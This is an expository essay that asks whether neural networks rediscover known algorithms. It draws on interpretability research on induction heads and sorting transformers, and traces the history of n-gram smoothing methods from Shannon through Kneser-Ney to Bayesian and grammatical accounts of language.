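# Will Learned Models Keep Implementing Known Algorithms? The Evidence from the History of Language Processing

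## What it means for a network to implement a known algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the insides of neural networks to find out how they turn inputs into outputs. A network learns from examples instead of following steps written by a programmer, so nobody knows in advance what procedure it will run. Researchers have to work backwards from the thousands, millions or billions of numbers that make up the trained network. Several times they have found a procedure that was already in the textbooks. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring hope in the field that networks trained on well-understood tasks will rediscover familiar algorithms.

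*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, that had learned to continue artificial strings of symbols. The transformers contained a circuit, meaning a small set of connected parts that together do one job. The circuit computes nearly the same estimator (a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from data) that speech engineers used around 1980, though nobody had built it into the transformers. That method, Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, guesses the next word by mixing what followed long stretches of matching text with what followed shorter ones.

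Larger models may also run procedures that people already know, in which case much of the work of understanding them is done. But the match between networks and known algorithms may occur only in small networks on simple tasks, and the largest models may run procedures that nobody has described. The answer depends on the evidence and on what "implements" means, since people use the word in several senses.

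### What a language model computes

A language model takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training scores each prediction with log loss, a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 when p = 0.5, about 4.6 when p = 0.01, and infinite when p = 0, so a model has to give some probability to every token that might come next. The training program then shifts the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times.

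Log loss depends only on the probabilities a network assigns, so two networks that compute the same probabilities by unrelated methods get the same score, whether or not either method has a name. If the random process that chose the text's source is known, the Bayes-optimal predictor achieves the lowest possible expected loss. It averages the next-token probabilities of every source that might have produced the text, weighting each source by its probability given the text so far.

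The main working parts of a transformer are neurons and attention heads. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a small hand-built network that uses two such neurons to compare two inputs. One computes x₁ − x₂, the other computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Both outputs are zero exactly when the inputs are equal, so together they record whether the inputs match.

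An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. It scores each available position, exponentiates the scores, divides each result by their total to get weights that add up to one, and outputs a weighted average of what it copies from those positions. For example, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to sort lists, using strings such as 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8, where SEP separates the unsorted list from the sorted one. When the model reaches the 3 after the separator, one part of an attention head puts most of the weight on the smallest number in the list that is larger than 3, and another part copies that number, 5, to the output. Their standard model had two heads, which had divided the range of numbers between them by the end of training.

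Heads also work together, most famously in the induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier match for the current context and predicts what followed it. In the string ABABA, an example from *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), some heads find an earlier A, others pick up the token after it, and the model predicts B. The smoothing circuit of 2026 is an induction head that also gives some weight to partial matches.

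### Switching parts off and swapping activations

A neuron's activity can correlate with a concept even if the rest of the network doesn't use that activity. The strictest definition of "mechanistic" that Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss therefore requires causal evidence, which researchers get by intervening in the network while it runs.

The crudest way to intervene on a network is to switch off one of its parts. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from many random starting points, mostly on lists of sixteen different whole numbers, and all the models learned to sort such lists perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, accuracy stayed at 100% in some models and fell to about zero in nearly all the others. Removing a part in this way can show whether a model needs it, but not what the part does. The effect can also depend on the input. Most of the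 models that needed their second layer still sorted correctly without it wherever the next number was one higher than the current one.

Swapping activations is more informative. Researchers run the network on one input, record the activations of some part (the numbers it outputs), and insert them while the network processes a different input. This is called activation patching, or an interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues discuss it using a puzzle from animal and child psychology, in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". A natural procedure is to check the first pair, check the second pair, and compare the two answers. If some group of neurons stores the answer for the first pair, then inserting its activations from an input where that pair matched into a run where it did not should flip the final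 answer without affecting the check on the second pair.

*Parasite Features* (2026) states the same idea formally. The researcher draws the hypothesised algorithm as a graph with inputs, an intermediate value and an output. They then replace the intermediate value with the value it takes on another input and leave everything else unchanged. The network passes the test if swapping the corresponding value inside it has the same effect on its output. A wrong hypothesis can easily match a network's ordinary outputs, but it is much less likely to predict the results of many swaps.

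### Three strengths of "implements"

Two programs can sort lists of whole numbers between 1 and 50 in different ways. The scanning program removes and outputs the smallest number in the list until the list is empty. The box program has fifty numbered boxes. It ticks the box for each number in the list, then outputs the numbers of the ticked boxes from left to right. Given 8, 3, 5, both programs output 3, 5, 8, and nobody could tell them apart by their outputs as long as no list contains a repeated number.

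Given the list 8, 3, 3, the scanning program outputs 3, 3, 8, but the box program outputs 3, 8, because a second tick in box 3 changes nothing. A programmer could fix this by keeping a tally in each box. The two programs would then agree on every list in the range, but they would still work differently. Halfway through a run, the scanning program would have output part of the answer, while the box program would have a row of tallies and no output.

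Saying that a network implements an algorithm can mean that the two give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, that they still agree on unusual inputs, or that they go through the same intermediate steps. Cognitive scientists faced this ambiguity long before transformers existed. The textbook *Mind Body World* (Dawson, 2013) uses "weak equivalence" for two systems that compute the same input-output function, and "strong equivalence" for two that also use the same algorithm on the same underlying architecture. Infinitely many algorithms compute any given function, so outputs alone cannot establish strong equivalence.

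Psychologists had to infer the steps a person takes to solve a problem. In work from 1972 that Dawson recounts, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a person think aloud while solving the letter-arithmetic puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. They turned the person's 2,186 words into a graph of 238 states of knowledge, then wrote a program of 14 rules that accounted for 75 to 80 percent of the graph. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can read and change every intermediate number in a network.

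The transformers studied by Gatmiry and colleagues are a real counterpart to the two sorting programs. At the training length, they all give the same, correct outputs. On longer lists, the models that rely on both attention layers still sort almost perfectly, while those that rely on one layer fail. The one-layer models also fail on runs of consecutive integers, even in short lists. Training hardly penalised this weakness because random lists of sixteen numbers seldom contain many that are close in value.

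The steps also differ. In a one-layer solution, attention spreads over three or four candidates for the next number, and later parts of the network apparently choose among them. In a two-layer solution, the first attention layer seems to supply an upper limit, and the second searches between the current number and that limit. When the researchers forced the second layer's attention onto a number they chose, the output almost always followed. Someone who checked only accuracy at the training length would conclude that all these models run one algorithm. The one-layer solutions did better on long lists when the task was to find the smallest number, so the two-layer solution is not better in general.

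Saying that a network follows the "same steps" as an algorithm means little without limits on how the two are matched. To compare them, someone has to specify which activations correspond to which step, and with enough freedom in that choice the comparison always succeeds. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others, which states that if a network solves a task, is large enough and meets a further technical condition, then for any algorithm for that task, some mapping makes the network an implementation of it. These mappings are extremely contorted, so most researchers allow only simple ones, such as rotations and other linear changes of coordinates.

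Geiger and colleagues defend the narrower practice because they think explanations should help with prediction. They cite work in which researchers located an algorithm's variables using only linear mappings, and could then better predict whether a model would get variants of the task right, such as when a price was in Turkish lira instead of dollars. A convoluted mapping that fits only the inputs already tested doesn't improve such predictions.

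On this scale, the smoothing result is fairly strong evidence within its small domain. D'Angelo and colleagues compared the probabilities. They also built a transformer by hand to run their estimator and found the same attention patterns in trained transformers.

### Legible parts, known algorithms and short descriptions

Arguments about whether people will understand large models tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a model's parts are legible, meaning that people can describe them well enough to predict what they do on new inputs. The second is that its procedure is a known algorithm, one that was described before anyone looked for it in a network. The third is that the whole model has a short description. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, draw part of this distinction by separating the study of what a network represents from the study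 of the operations it performs on those representations. For example, a researcher may find a neuron that represents floppy ears without knowing how the network uses it.

Image classifiers show that parts can be legible even when the other two claims fail. Some of them recognise a dog by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combining the results. This method is easy to follow, but it is not a textbook algorithm, and it does not lead to a short account of the whole network. The classifier GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, which according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* differ slightly in the droopiness, length and surroundings they respond to. A complete description would have to list them all, along with everything else in the network.

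Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", thinks people could translate a neural network back into code they can follow, but that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. In a later essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, he warned that people often want a short explanation from interpretability, when they should expect the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large computer program.

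A network can implement a known algorithm even if its neurons make no sense one at a time. Geiger and colleagues report such a case for the puzzle with two pairs of objects. In a network trained on the puzzle, researchers could find no groups of neurons that matched the steps of the natural procedure. They then treated the activations of a layer as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and when they rotated the axes, they found the steps. They were able to find the procedure because psychologists had already proposed it, so they knew what to test for.

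A known algorithm can also have a very long description. The oldest language models predict the next word using a one-line rule and a table of how often each short word sequence occurs, which can have billions of entries. If a network stored such a table along axes rotated away from its neurons, it would be running a textbook algorithm, but its individual neurons would be unreadable and the network as a whole would have no short description.

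A short, true description of a network can leave out how it works. In one of the artificial tasks that D'Angelo and colleagues used, the symbols that follow one context resemble those that follow related contexts. A single sentence defines the Bayes-optimal predictor for this task, but no simple formula computes it. If a network's probabilities matched that predictor's, we could truthfully say that it predicts as well as anything could, but that would not explain what its parts do or whether its procedure has a name.

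Whether a procedure counts as known may also depend on how detailed the description is. In broad outline, the sorting transformers resemble the scanning program, which textbooks call selection sort, in that they output the smallest number, then the next smallest, and so on. They do this by setting an upper limit and searching below it, a finer detail that Gatmiry and colleagues describe in terms of their own.

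### Olah's curve

Olah sketched a graph for a talk in about 2017 showing both a hope and a fear about stronger models. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). The graph plots how easy models are to interpret against how strong they are. The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret because anyone can read off the coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are confusing. Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes instead.

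The curve then rises again. Olah had found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet, and he expected models' concepts to become crisper up to about human-level performance. After that, he guessed, they would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Olah coauthored, had already raised the possibility of abstractions that natural language has no words for.

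The curve is about legibility, and only indirectly about known algorithms. Still, "crisp but alien" usefully describes a procedure that matches nothing in the literature but whose parts people could in principle learn to read. A commenter on Hubinger's post asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any human, would fall on the graph. Olah replied that he could only speculate, but he supposed that the program must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He took the downward slope to represent abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more work to master. Hubinger suggested that the decline might disappear if AI systems helped with the interpretation.

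The graph is weak evidence, by Olah's own account. He called it a vague intuition that might or might not be true, in a comment under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a post in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that the curve holds for language models at all.

Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post for the AI Alignment Forum, questioned the evidence for increasingly crisp concepts, which came from image classifiers that appeared to use nearly human ones. Filan thought this evidence weak because nobody yet knew how the networks constructed those concepts, and because a wide enough search for the image that most activates a given neuron produces bizarre pictures that resemble nothing. Even if a network uses concepts that are easy to understand, they may be hard to recover from its weights. People easily grasp each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists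 struggle to recover them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain.

Filan's test case was Go, where mathematicians have a satisfactory theory of the last stage of the game. Researchers could therefore look for a known procedure inside a superhuman program. Programs stronger than AlphaGo had been openly available for a couple of years by then, but as far as Filan was aware, nobody knew whether they used the theory.

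## Word counts, smoothing and backoff, 1948 to 2007

To recognise a known estimator inside a network, we need known estimators to compare it with. For next-word prediction, most of these come from engineers who worked on telephony, speech recognition and data compression between the 1940s and the 2000s. They started by counting short sequences of words, and spent most of their effort on estimating probabilities for sequences that did not appear in their data.

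### Shannon's approximations to English

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, treated written English in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) as the output of a random process that picks each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it. When all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the process produced noise such as XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ. When each letter depended on the two before it, the sample contained strings that could almost pass for English, such as WHEY, BIRS and GROCID. Shannon then used whole words, each depending on the previous one, and got a passage that begins THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER.

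Shannon drew the word samples by hand. He opened a book at random, read until he found the current word, wrote down the word after it, and then searched another page for that new word. This gave each continuation its correct probability without his having to compile a table. To choose each word from the previous two, he would have had to search for a particular pair of words, and he stopped because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

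Engineers now call these n-gram models. An n-gram is a sequence of n words or letters, and the model predicts the last item from the n − 1 before it. A bigram model therefore uses one previous word, and a trigram model uses two. Noam Chomsky later rejected such models as accounts of grammar, but they were still by far the most common language models in the late 1990s.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, published in 1951, Shannon measured how much a longer context helps in predicting the next letter. He used entropy in bits per letter, which is the lowest average log loss, in base 2, that any predictor with that much context can reach. The entropy is 4.70 bits if all 26 letters are equally likely, 4.14 using letter frequencies, 3.56 using the frequencies of letter pairs, and about 3.3 using those of triples. Shannon could not continue the series this way because there were no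 frequency tables for longer sequences.

English speakers have learned the language's statistics over much longer stretches of text, so Shannon used a person as the predictor. The subject guessed each letter of an unfamiliar passage in turn, trying again until right. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the first guess was right 79 times. A larger test used a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. The first guess was right 47 times out of 100 when the subject knew the three preceding letters, and 80 times out of 100 in a similar test when the subject knew about a hundred.

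The list of guess numbers (1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on) contains the same information as the text, because an exact copy of the subject, making the same guesses, could use it to reconstruct every letter. From the frequencies of these numbers, Shannon calculated that English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the context is about a hundred letters long. The data were noisy. The upper limit should never rise as the context grows, but adding one letter raised it from 2.2 bits to 2.8, and adding another lowered it to 1.8. Still, the fall from about 3 bits with two letters of context to about 1 with a hundred is large, so much of what makes English predictable lies outside the last two letters.

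### Eight trillion word triples

A longer context helps a counting model only if the longer sequences appear in the text it counts. An alphabet of 27 symbols allows 19,683 letter triples, and a few books will cover the common ones. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion word triples. *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1999) used a vocabulary of this size with 243 million words of American newspaper text. Even if every triple in that text were different, it would contain only about one in 33,000 of the possible triples.

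Most of the eight trillion possible triples are nonsense, but many sensible ones were missing too. After Chen and Goodman trained a simple trigram model on ten million sentences, about 40 percent of its total loss on new text came from triples that the training text did not contain.

The obvious estimate of the probability of a word w after a context h is its relative frequency. If c(h) is the number of times the context occurred, and c(h w) the number of times w came next, then

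p(w | h) = c(h w) / c(h).

This formula gives the training text a higher probability than any other n-gram model of the same length could, but it fails on new text. An example in Chen and Goodman's longer 1998 report has three training sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book", and "She read a book by Cher". A bigram model gives the new sentence "John read a book" a probability of about 0.06, but it gives "Cher read a book" zero because "read" never follows "Cher" in the training sentences. A speech recogniser multiplies a sentence's probability by a measure of how well the sentence fits the sound, so it could never output "Cher read a book", however clearly someone said it.

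Smoothing adjusts the raw estimates to prevent this, usually by lowering the high probabilities a little and raising the low ones.

### Adding to the counts

The oldest remedy, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to pretend that every possible word followed the context once more than it did. In the general version the pretended count is α, usually between 0 and 1. With V words in the vocabulary, the estimate becomes

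p(w | h) = (c(h w) + α) / (c(h) + αV).

With α = 1 and the toy corpus's vocabulary of eleven words, "Cher read a book" gets a probability of about 0.00003 and "John read a book" about 0.0001, both believable.

With a realistic vocabulary, the added counts outweigh the observed ones. Suppose a context has occurred 100 times and one word followed it 60 of those times, so that its relative frequency is 0.6. Adding one to each of 20,000 counts lowers the estimate to 61/20,100, or about 0.003, and gives almost all the probability to words that never followed the context. Setting α to 0.01 raises the estimate to 0.2, still far too low. The method also treats all unseen words alike, so after a new context it gives "the" and "asbestos" the same probability.

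A better estimate of how much probability to reserve for new events comes from a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that also bears Alan Turing's name. Let n(r) be the number of different n-grams that occurred exactly r times. The Good–Turing method replaces the count r with

r* = (r + 1) × n(r + 1) / n(r).

We can see why by hiding one item at a time. Suppose a corpus consists of 100,000 word pairs, among which 30,000 different pairs occur once and 9,000 occur twice. If we hide each of the 100,000 in turn, the hidden pair is missing from the rest of the corpus in 30,000 cases, so new pairs should get about 30 percent of the probability. In 18,000 cases (two for each of the 9,000 pairs), the hidden pair appears exactly once in the rest of the corpus. Dividing these 18,000 cases among the 30,000 pairs with a count of one gives 0.6 each, so a pair that occurred once should count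 as 0.6 of an occurrence.

The formula works well when the n(r) are large. It gives no way to divide the 30 percent among the pairs that never occurred, so Chen and Goodman describe it as a tool for building other methods.

### Using a shorter context

A model can use shorter contexts to tell unseen sequences apart. Neubig's *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) gives the example sentences "i am from pittsburgh", "i study at a university" and "my mother is from utah". The phrase "am from utah" never occurs in them, but "from utah" does, which is a good reason to expect the longer phrase.

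Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer's method of 1980, the one that later turned up in small transformers, uses this evidence by interpolation, or mixing. If h′ is the context h without its earliest word, the recursive form is

p(w | h) = λ(h) × c(h w)/c(h) + (1 − λ(h)) × p(w | h′),

where the weight λ(h) lies between 0 and 1. In Neubig's example, with all weights at one half, the probability of "utah" after "am from" takes three steps. Its overall frequency is 1 in 17, counting the full stops. After "from" its frequency is 1 in 2, and averaging the two gives about 0.28. After "am from" its frequency is zero, so the final average is 0.14.

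Engineers set aside some text that was not used for the counts and choose the weights that predict it best. If they chose the weights to fit the text that supplied the counts, the longest context would get all the weight, because its frequencies reproduce that text best. A single weight for all contexts works badly, because frequencies are more reliable for a context that occurred a thousand times than for one that occurred twice. But there is again too little data to set a separate weight for every context. In 1983, Lalit Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer proposed a compromise in which contexts with similar counts share a weight.

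Slava Katz's method of 1987 uses the shorter context only when the longer one has no count to offer. Engineers call this backoff:

p(w | h) = d × c(h w)/c(h) if c(h w) is above zero,

p(w | h) = γ(h) × p(w | h′) otherwise.

The factor d comes from Good–Turing and is close to r*/r, so a pair that occurred once might keep 0.6 of its count. Katz suggested leaving counts above five undiscounted because he considered large counts reliable. The factor γ(h) distributes the probability freed by the discounts so that the probabilities add up to one. If a word has followed the context even once, Katz's rule estimates its probability without using the shorter context, whereas interpolation always uses it.

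Katz had little evidence for the method. On a test of 100 sentences, his trigram model had a perplexity of 88, against 89 for Jelinek–Mercer and 91 for a third method. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits per word, so a perplexity of 88 corresponds to choosing among 88 equally likely words. The original rule was also flawed. For some contexts it discounted nothing, which left no probability for new words and could make the loss on a test text infinite. Chen and Goodman had to correct this.

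### Kneser–Ney and the word "Francisco"

Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney built their 1995 method on a simpler discount. Ney and others had already proposed subtracting the same amount D, between 0 and 1, from every count above zero. This agrees with what Good–Turing predicts from real text, where Kenneth Church and William Gale had found that the gap between r and r* hardly changes once r reaches three. If T(h) is the number of different words that have followed h, the subtractions free D × T(h) of its c(h) occurrences. The shorter context then decides who gets them:

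p(w | h) = max(c(h w) − D, 0)/c(h) + D × T(h)/c(h) × p(w | h′).

Kneser and Ney changed the last factor, p(w | h′). In earlier methods, it was the ordinary smoothed frequency of the word after the shorter context. But the shorter context matters mostly when the longer one has few or no counts, so the factor should instead measure how likely the word is to appear in a new context.

The standard example is "Francisco", which may be common in a newspaper but follow only "San". In a made-up corpus of 10,000 tokens with 1,000 distinct word pairs, suppose "Francisco" occurs 50 times and "glasses" 20 times.

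| Word | Occurrences | Plain frequency | Distinct preceding words | Continuation probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Francisco | 50 | 50/10,000 = 0.005 | 1 | 1/1,000 = 0.001 |
| glasses | 20 | 20/10,000 = 0.002 | 15 | 15/1,000 = 0.015 |

Suppose the model has to predict the word after "reading", and neither "glasses" nor "Francisco" followed "reading" in the corpus. By plain frequency, "Francisco" is two and a half times as likely as "glasses". The continuation probability, which is the number of distinct words that precede a word divided by the number of distinct word pairs, makes "glasses" fifteen times as likely as "Francisco". The bigram count still predicts "Francisco" well after "San".

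Counting distinct pairs also has a mathematical justification. Averaged over all contexts, a smoothed bigram model should still produce each word as often as it occurs in the corpus. With D = 0.75, the discount removes 0.75 of an occurrence from "Francisco", which appears in one distinct pair, and 15 × 0.75 = 11.25 occurrences from "glasses", which appears in 15. Over all 1,000 pairs it removes 750. To restore the balance, the fallback distribution has to return 11.25/750 = 0.015 of that total to "glasses" and 0.75/750 = 0.001 to "Francisco", which are their continuation probabilities. Kneser and Ney used this requirement to motivate their rule, but their version needed approximations because they combined it with backoff. Chen and Goodman used interpolation, for which the derivation is exact.

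### Chen and Goodman's comparison

By the mid-1990s there were many smoothing methods and hardly any way to choose among them. Most studies had compared two methods on one or two text collections, using a single training size. Chen and Goodman first reported a broader comparison in a 1996 conference paper, which covered Jelinek–Mercer, Katz and the method of Church and Gale. They also proposed two methods of their own, which they later dropped after finding that Kneser–Ney did consistently better.

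The 1999 version used four collections: the Brown corpus (one million words from varied sources), the newspaper text, three million words of telephone conversation, and 130 million words of broadcast news. Training sets ranged from 100 sentences to ten million. For each training set, Chen and Goodman set aside three further blocks of 2,500 sentences, two for tuning and one for testing. They tuned every method automatically at each size, a step earlier studies had skipped. Tuning mattered because a badly chosen parameter could worsen the result by anything from a few hundredths of a bit per word to more than a bit.

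Kneser–Ney beat every rival on all four collections and at all training sizes. The ranking of the other methods depended on the data. Jelinek–Mercer was better than Katz on small training sets, but Katz was better on large ones. For trigrams on news text, Katz overtook it at around 50,000 to 100,000 sentences. Katz could not have found this in his own comparison because he used only one training set.

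The best smoothing method could beat a mediocre one by 0.2 bits per word or more, which is about a 13 percent difference in perplexity. In a separate test with twenty trigram models, a speech recogniser's word-error rate fell by about 5.4 percentage points for each bit of improvement. At that rate, a 0.2-bit gain from better smoothing would lower the error rate by about one percentage point.

Chen and Goodman also looked for the source of Kneser–Ney's advantage by grouping the test n-grams by how often they had occurred in training. The method was unremarkable on frequent n-grams but gained on rare ones, most of all on those with a count of zero, which they attributed to its unusual fallback distribution. They also found that the ideal discount rises steeply over the first few counts and then levels off, so they gave Kneser–Ney separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more.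 This modified version did better still, and nearly twenty years later Neubig still described it as a standard method for n-gram models.

### Cruder rules and more data

Some of the weak methods worked reasonably well when the training set was large. Adding a small constant to the counts was usually much worse than the baseline, a plain form of Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, but was competitive with it for bigrams trained on ten million newspaper sentences. A backoff version of Witten–Bell smoothing, a method from text compression, did extremely poorly on small training sets but was competitive with Katz and Jelinek–Mercer on very large ones.

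Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google took this much further in 2007, in work on machine translation. They called their rule "stupid backoff". Its score for a word is the relative frequency after the longest context in which the word has occurred, multiplied by 0.4 for every word dropped from the context to get there:

S(w | h) = c(h w)/c(h) if c(h w) is above zero,

S(w | h) = 0.4 × S(w | h′) otherwise.

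Stupid backoff does not discount. The scores of the words that have followed a context already add up to one, and every other word also gets a score, so the total exceeds one. The scores are therefore not probabilities, and log loss doesn't apply to them, but a translation program only has to rank candidate sentences. Because the rule needs only counts, the Google team could train it on up to two trillion tokens. As the training data grew, the quality of the translations approached that achieved with Kneser–Ney.

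To see why, suppose a context has occurred 1,000 times, followed 600 times by one word and once by another. Stupid backoff scores the two words 0.6 and 0.001. Kneser–Ney with a discount of 0.75 gives them about 0.599 and 0.00025, plus a small contribution from the shorter context. The two scores are almost equal for the common word but may differ by a factor of up to four for the rare one. With more data, more of the test text consists of words that have often been seen in their contexts, and for these the two methods give almost the same score.

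Many estimators agree on common phrases, just as the two sorting programs agree on lists without repeats, and only rare or new contexts show how they differ. A network trained on an enormous text may also lose very little by treating common phrases crudely, so we shouldn't assume that larger training sets always lead to more refined estimators.

However, whether data are plentiful depends on the length of the context. Engineers with more text usually used longer n-grams, which made most of the counts small again. With several million training sentences, 5-gram models could beat trigram models by more than 0.2 bits per word, and the choice of smoothing method still mattered for the 5-gram models.

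Long contexts are also where neural networks eventually outperformed all these methods. In *N-gram Is Back*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2022) trained a Kneser–Ney 5-gram model and a transformer of the GPT-2 design on about 101 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Their perplexities were 116.4 and 22.2 respectively, a difference of about 2.4 bits per word. The 5-gram model came close to the transformer on three of five equal groups of sentences, and slightly beat it on one. But Li and colleagues had formed the groups by sorting the sentences by the 5-gram model's score, which favours that model in the group where it scored best. A rule that uses only the last four words cannot match the transformer's overall score.

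### An explanation after eleven years

Kneser–Ney was the best smoothing method for some years before anyone could satisfactorily explain why it worked so well. The argument about restoring each word's overall frequency explains the continuation counts but not the fixed discount. Modified Kneser–Ney also predicts better even though it violates the frequency requirement. In 2004 Goodman offered an explanation by showing that the backoff version resembles a maximum-entropy model, a different kind of statistical model, but that model performed worse than Kneser–Ney.

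*A Bayesian Interpretation of Interpolated Kneser-Ney* (Teh, 2006) starts from the prior belief that the words following "my reading" are distributed much like those following "reading", and that these in turn resemble the distribution of words in general. Bayesian inference then combines this belief with the counts. David MacKay and Linda Peto had built such a model in the 1990s using the Dirichlet distribution, which amounts to adding imaginary counts, but it predicted poorly. Teh replaced the Dirichlet distribution with the more general Pitman–Yor process, which also subtracts from the counts.

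Statisticians describe the process with a story about restaurants. Each context is a restaurant, each occurrence of a word in that context is a customer, and the dish the customer eats is the word. A new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of customers already there minus a discount d, or starts a new table. For each new table, an extra customer enters the restaurant for the next shorter context, and the table serves the dish that customer eats there.

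Now suppose that all the customers who eat the same dish in a restaurant share one table. The 50 occurrences of "Francisco" are 50 customers at one table in the restaurant for "San", and they account for one customer in the restaurant for the empty context. The 20 occurrences of "glasses" are spread over 15 restaurants, with one table in each, and account for 15 customers. These are the continuation counts. The general formula for the next word after a context h is

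p(w | h) = (c(h w) − d × t(h w))/(θ + c(h)) + (θ + d × t(h))/(θ + c(h)) × p(w | h′),

where t(h w) is the number of tables serving w, t(h) is the number of tables in the whole restaurant, and θ is a second parameter of the process. With θ = 0 and one table per dish, t(h) is the number of different words that have followed the context, and the formula becomes interpolated Kneser–Ney exactly. In Teh's model, then, Kneser–Ney is an approximation. The full calculation would average over all the ways of seating the customers, including those in which several tables serve the same dish.

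Sharon Goldwater, Thomas Griffiths and Mark Johnson independently noticed the same connection, also in 2006, but did not test it with experiments. They had another reason to think the Pitman–Yor process suits language. Like word frequencies, the frequencies it produces follow a power law, in which a few items are very common and a great many are rare. Shannon had used the same regularity in 1951 to estimate the entropy of English words, taking the probability of the nth most common word to be about 0.1/n.

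If Kneser–Ney is an approximation to Teh's model, a more careful calculation in that model should predict better. Teh tested this with trigrams on 16 million words of news text and found that it did predict better than Kneser–Ney. But it did slightly worse than modified Kneser–Ney, which Chen and Goodman had reached by measuring discounts and adjusting the formula. So the theory explains the 1995 method very well, but its improved version only in part. It also predicts that the average discount grows slowly with the count, as Chen and Goodman had found. *Power Law Discounting for N-gram Language Models* (Huang and Renals, 2010) used this to turn the Bayesian model into a smoothing rule that needs about as little computation as Kneser–Ney.

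This history suggests that a method can be unfamiliar only temporarily. If someone in 1990 had found a network whose predictions in new contexts depended on how many different words had preceded each candidate word, they would have found no such rule in the literature on smoothing and might have reported an unfamiliar estimator. In 1995 they could have matched it to a published method, and by 2006 they could have derived it from a plausible assumption about language.

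The comparison makes networks look easier to explain than they are, though. Kneser and Ney published a two-line formula, and explaining it took eleven years. A researcher with a trained network has to extract the formula before explaining it. People who invent estimators by hand also consider only rules they can write down and program. Training has no such restriction, so a network's procedure might remain unfamiliar simply because it is too long for anyone to have proposed.

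## Rules against statistics, 1957 to 2019

Many linguists thought that counting words was the wrong way to study language, however well engineers smoothed the counts. From the late 1950s, Noam Chomsky and his followers held that speakers know grammatical categories and rules. These rules build sentences as trees, in which a noun phrase and a verb phrase form a sentence and each phrase can contain smaller phrases. Engineers in Shannon's tradition thought that a machine could process language using only probabilities estimated from text.

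Although neither side was talking about trained neural networks, Chomsky's view suggests that a system that handles language well should contain something that functions like categories, trees and rules, while the engineers' view suggests many numbers that may or may not correspond to anything in a grammar book.

### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers accept only the first as grammatical. Chomsky assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He argued that any statistical model would therefore reject both for the same reason, so it could not capture what speakers know about grammar. In 1969 he called the "probability of a sentence" an entirely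 useless notion.

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that this argument assumes a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. Smoothed models give unseen events some probability, and Good had published the Good–Turing smoothing method four years before Chomsky's book appeared.

Pereira also tried the two sentences on a small bigram model that has no separate probability for every pair of words. Instead it passes from one word to the next through one of 16 hidden classes. If x is the current word and y the next, then

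p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(y | c),

where the sum runs over the classes c. Suppose that after "green" the model picks a certain class half the time, and that this class consists mostly of nouns and produces "ideas" with probability 0.001. These figures are invented, but they show how "green ideas" can get a probability of at least 0.0005 even if the two words never occurred together. "Ideas green" gets much less if the classes that usually follow "ideas" seldom produce adjectives.

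The model learns its classes from unlabelled text using a procedure called expectation–maximization, or EM. EM starts from arbitrary probabilities and uses them to estimate how likely each class is to have linked each pair of neighbouring words. It then treats these estimates as counts, computes new probabilities from them, and repeats. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a full table of word pairs would have 400 million entries, while the class model needs about 640,000. The class model can't store a separate probability for every pair, so it has to give similar probabilities to words with similar neighbours.

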